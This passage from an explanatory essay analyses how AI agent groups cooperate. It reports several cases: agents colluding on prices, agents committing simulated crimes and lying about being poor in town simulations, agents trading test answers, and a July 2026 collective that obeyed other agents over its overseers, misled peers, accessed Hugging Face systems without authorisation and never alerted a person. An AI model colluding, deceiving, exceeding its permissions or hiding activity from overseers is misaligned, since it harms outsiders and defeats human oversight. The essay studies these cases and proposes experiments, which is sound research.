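Similar agents can also cooperate well in ways that disadvantage people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, and told each to maximise its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

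In the textbook version of this game, customers all buy from the cheapest seller. If *n* sellers charge the same price, each gets 1/*n* of the profit, but a seller that slightly undercuts the rest gets almost all of it for one round. If the others respond by selling at cost forever, undercutting does not raise a seller's expected profit when the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is two thirds with three sellers and seven eighths with eight. Retaliation works here because the other sellers' price cuts take sales directly from the seller that cut first, although they also lower everyone's profits.

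Selection by shop owners could therefore preserve the agreement. Customers might be better off with a lasting balance that included some defectors, since one seller that keeps cutting its price can force the others to cut theirs too.

### Five simulated towns

Longer simulations let agents make laws, form relationships and commit crimes. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) created five towns with ten agents each and planned to run them for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The towns otherwise had the same roles, rules and starting resources.

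Agents had more than 120 tools and could go to places such as a library, a town hall and a police station. They needed credits to restore their energy, and died if it ran out. They presented their achievements, and the other agents voted on who deserved credits. New laws needed 70% support. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for stealing, punching and burning buildings.

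The instructions told agents that physical dominance could raise their influence, but also that violence was criminal. Any agent in the role of "conflict mediator" was told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The frequency of crime in these towns is therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would attack others without such encouragement.

Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's first report on the simulations, gives these results from one representative run of each town:

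| Model | Crimes | Survivors out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| All four models | 352 | 3 |

Akkil and colleagues later counted 237 punches, thefts and acts of arson in the mixed town. The towns' totals cover different lengths of time. Grok's agents committed far fewer crimes overall than Gemini's, but each group committed about 46 per day while the Grok town lasted.

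Crime did not predict survival. The ten Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed only two and all died. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, examined the original logs and concluded that agents apparently died from lack of energy rather than from attacks. They also found that the criminals gained nothing of value from their crimes. Much of the crime was therefore not strictly selfish, and we can learn little from the deaths about whether selfishness is an advantage.

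The Claude town was peaceful, but some of its agents exploited generous neighbours by lying, which a count of crimes alone would have missed. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against their credit records and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town in which agents falsely claimed to be poor, usually to get credits from others. They confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The Claude town lasted about four times as long as the Grok town, so its daily rate was only slightly higher.

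### Whether neighbours changed the agents

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. For Gemini, the figure fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three out of 8,168 actions in the mixed one.

Differences in roles make these comparisons uncertain. In the mixed town, each role belonged to a single model, and the conflict mediator was a Gemini agent. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulation with a newer Grok model, the mediator committed about 90% of the crimes in one set of runs. The original Grok agents may have looked calmer in the mixed town partly because none of them had this role. However, the role did not by itself lead to many crimes, since the Gemini mediator committed only three.

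The "risk researcher" broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the Grok town, and in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. The two agents had the same role, which suggests that the model mattered, but they also had different neighbours. The Claude risk researcher committed all three of the Claude agents' crimes in the mixed town, so these crimes are weak evidence that Claude agents learned bad habits from others.

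Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Emergence AI reports that the levelling-off coincided with the deaths of seven agents. Two Gemini agents had committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the later count, and one of them was removed by a vote in which it cast the deciding ballot against itself. The levelling-off may not show that the agents had reached a balance, because losing a frequent offender can end a crime wave even if no other agent changes its behaviour.

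### Change without inheritance

In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' version, five runs of three simulated days each produced between 2 and 123 crimes under identical rules, so much depends on chance. Akkil and colleagues say that the general character of each original town was consistent across several runs, which makes the contrast between Claude and Gemini more credible. Smaller differences between single runs could easily be due to chance.

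The tests in the rebuilt town also included penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record-keeping system used in these tests, so they had an interest in the results, but they published every run. In one set of runs, the agent in the conflict role received 54 of the 57 penalties and still committed 86% of the crimes. A punished agent typically committed another crime within one simulated hour.

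A penalty that doesn't change an agent's behaviour could still matter under selection. If it made the agent less successful and owners copied successful agents, that agent would be copied less often. These simulations could not test this because none of the agents were copied.

None of the five original towns gained a new agent. The mixed town approved adding one, but it never appeared. Both Claude agents were apparently among that town's three survivors, so Claude's share of the population rose from 20% to 67%. If three of the original ten agents had survived at random, the chance of both Claude agents being among them would have been about 1 in 15. Even if their caution helped them survive, there were no new agents to inherit it.

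A single run without inheritance can show a new way to cheat or make peace and how quickly other agents imitate it, but not whether that behaviour would keep spreading over generations or whether the shares of cooperators and defectors would recover after a disturbance. To find out, researchers could start new towns with the instructions and memories of successful agents, and compare them with towns whose founders they chose at random. They would also need to try several starting mixtures, because a town that begins with one conflict-seeking agent may end differently from one that begins with five.

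## Collectives that formed outside planned experiments

Some groups of agents have formed by accident or on websites open to anyone's agent. Nobody chose their members or set up a comparison group, so it is harder to tell why they behaved as they did. But their cooperation both helped and harmed people outside the group.

### Rivals that share their work

EinsteinArena is a website where AI agents compete on unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem has a forum, a public ranking and a program that scores solutions. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), who built the site, report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that agents beat the best known results on 11 problems between its launch in March 2026 and May.

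One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The record was 593. One agent found an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped slightly, and several others refined it. An agent called KawaiiCorgi then used a different method to remove the last overlaps. Bianchi and colleagues later had agents extend the result to 604, so only the step to 594 came from independent agents.

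The site rewards agents only with a place in the ranking. It publishes the best solutions, so an agent that takes first place shows its rivals how to match it. A rival must then beat that score by a minimum margin, so it cannot win by making a trivial change to a copied solution. Under these rules, even an agent that pursues only its own rank adds to the information available to the others.

Forum posts are different because no rule makes an agent explain its methods. Suppose ten agents compete for first place, and one has an idea that makes it twice as likely to win as any other. Its chance of winning is 2 in 11, or 18%, if it keeps the idea to itself, but only 10% if it posts the idea and everyone uses it. Agents posted ideas anyway. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge the tension between competing and sharing, but they did not measure free-riding.

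Researchers could compare how much each agent took from others with how much it explained in return, because the site keeps the forum posts and every submission that improved an agent's own best score. They would also need to know who owns the agents, which the site does not collect, because two agents that help each other may have the same owner, who loses nothing when they share.

Agents on EinsteinArena also found flaws in the scoring programs, and Bianchi and colleagues kept fixing them. In the Google DeepMind experiment, whistleblowers asked for similar fixes, but nobody was reading their complaints. This difference may help explain why public sharing spread useful mathematics on EinsteinArena but spread a cheat in the Google DeepMind experiment.

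### Weak reciprocity on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, with no shared task. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. If the chance that an agent returns a favour is also roughly 3.3%, direct reciprocity would sustain helping only if the recipient gained at least about 30 times what the helper gave up.

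Reputation was no more useful. Agents cast only 1,084 downvotes on all those comments, and the agent with the highest reputation score had written just four posts. Neither mechanism would have done much to deter an agent from exploiting others.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found some signs of norm enforcement in a smaller sample. Posts containing instructions drew a higher proportion of warnings than other posts. However, they identified both instructions and warnings by keywords, so a post could count as an instruction because it contained the word "use". They also had no data on whether any agent changed its behaviour after a warning.

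Direct evidence of cooperation is also weak. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma in which agents on Moltbook succeeded at 6.7% of cooperative tasks. Some of the social activity may have come from people, since *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that people with an access key could post as any registered agent.

The agents did respond to instructions. Their software fetched a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. How much agents help one another on such a site may therefore depend more on the checklist than on which agents do well.

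### Agents that risked their own scores

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during a test formed a collective, and some risked their own task scores for it. This is hard to explain because training rewards high scores, so it should discourage habits that lower them.

Reciprocity can explain milder cooperation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes an earlier case in which agents, probably OpenAI's, traded answers on a timed test. Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares the two cases and finds no documented sacrifice in the earlier one. An agent that gives an answer may get one back, but an agent whose run has ended can get nothing in return.

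Simon also warns that neither an agent's actions nor its stated reasons establish its motive. The explanations below therefore cover what training might have rewarded and under what conditions agents make sacrifices.

### Training with a shared reward

One hypothesis is that developers trained the agents in teams and rewarded each agent for the whole team's results. Suppose five copies of a model work on separate tasks, each with a 20% chance of success. One copy can abandon its own task to run an experiment that raises each of the others' chances to 30%.

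If each copy receives only its own reward, the expected reward of the copy that makes the sacrifice falls from 0.2 to 0, so training discourages sacrifice. If every copy receives the team's total, the sacrifice raises each copy's expected reward from 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Training therefore makes sacrifice more likely, even though the copy that made it solved nothing.

A team can also have too much sacrifice. If each sacrifice adds another 10 percentage points to the remaining copies' chances, two sacrifices again give a total of 1.2, three give 1.0 and five give nothing. Suppose each copy decides independently and makes the sacrifice with probability *y*. The expected total is

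5(1 − *y*)(0.2 + 0.4*y*)

which is highest when *y* is 25%. Training would raise the probability when it is below this level and lower it when it is above. A shared reward could therefore produce a stable balance in which every copy sometimes sacrifices its own task, rather than a mixture of selfless and selfish agents.

The shared reward has the same effect as relatedness in kin selection, because benefits to others help the habit spread. Developers can share only part of the reward, as OpenAI did when it trained agents to play the video game Dota 2. If a fraction *s* of each copy's reward is the team's average and the rest is its own result, Hamilton's rule applies with *r* = *s*/(5 − 4*s*). In the example, the first sacrifice gives the others 0.4 in total and lowers the copy's own result by 0.2, so *r* must be above one half, which means the developer must share more than about 83% of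 the reward.

OpenAI confirms part of this story in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it says that it trains some agents to work together and believes the unauthorised collaboration grew out of this. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that training reinforced such collaboration when it appeared. OpenAI does not say in either account that agents shared a reward, or that training reinforced sacrifice. The July test scored agents separately, so a habit of sacrifice learned in teams would have been misplaced there, just as a bird's habit of feeding the chicks in its nest is misplaced when one of them is a cuckoo.

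### Following instructions from other agents

The agents may also have simply been doing as they were told. In training where one agent delegates work to others, the helpers learn to carry out assignments and may not need to know how these serve the larger task. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI thinks this training played an important part in making agents defer to one another. A helper trained this way might accept an assignment from any agent that seemed to be in charge, even if the work went against the helper's own interests.

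METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI describes an agent that doubted whether an action was allowed but went ahead after another agent told it to. Moltbook's agents also followed a checklist closely, although their owners had chosen to install it.

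METR found that some agents volunteered for risky experiments. One set up an experiment whose result it would never see, reasoning that this would help its peers and "would be altruistic". Nobody had requested this sacrifice, so instructions cannot easily explain it, unless the agent inferred from the group's earlier messages that it should help.

### Having little to lose

Many of these agents may have had no realistic chance of success on their own tasks, in which case they would have lost nothing by abandoning them. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the collective discussed.

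METR found that agents recruiting for risky experiments looked for others with little of their working budget left. The recruiters also reassured some agents that they had no score left to lose. This was sometimes false, because agents wrongly believed that a rule had already disqualified them. Those agents could give up a real chance of passing without knowing it.

Having little to lose makes sacrifice easier, but it doesn't explain why an agent would help instead of just stopping. METR describes a general inclination to help peers, which could have come from shared rewards, training to follow instructions or something else. Having little to lose therefore better explains which agents made sacrifices than why any did. Even that pattern is uncertain, because recruiters targeted such agents and others might also have agreed if asked.

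### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could give teams of five agents separate scores and harmless tasks, then vary one condition at a time. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Agent's own chance of success rises | Benefit to the others rises | Nobody asks for a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward in training | Less sacrifice | More sacrifice | Some sacrifice continues |
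| Following instructions | Little change | Little change | Sacrifice mostly stops |
| Little to lose | Much less sacrifice | Little change | Depends on why agents help |

A useful test would be for one agent to ask another for a sacrifice that clearly helps nobody. An agent that just follows instructions would agree, but one that had learned to raise the team's total would refuse. Researchers should randomly select which agents are asked, so that recruiters' preferences don't distort the results.

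These tests would show what triggers sacrifice in a finished model, but not how training produced that behavior. To learn that, researchers could train two versions of the same starting model on the same tasks with the same means of communication, rewarding one for individual results and the other for the team's total. If only the second version made sacrifices, that would be strong evidence for the shared-reward hypothesis. If both did, that would show that sacrifice can develop without a shared reward.

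In response to the incident, OpenAI is developing training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If models trained this way still cooperate but stop making sacrifices for strangers who ask, the instruction hypothesis would become more likely. The comparison would be less clear if OpenAI also changed other parts of training.

### The cost to outsiders

Agents in the July collective cooperated in ways that harmed outsiders, as selling agents did when they agreed on prices. Members of the collective gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part, but Simon notes that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting a person, and none did. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, nearly a quarter of the agents raised the alarm about cheating.

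Training agents to be more cooperative could make this problem worse. Anderson argues that agents which readily adopt a group's goals are more likely to collude on a large scale. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions may free-ride or claim credit for others' work, and competitive training may lead to conflict and exploitation.

The July collective's efforts did not even improve its members' test scores, according to OpenAI. The company afterwards quarantined the model mainly responsible. That model was willing to help its own copies, but this did not protect it from selection by people, who also had to consider the harm to everyone else.
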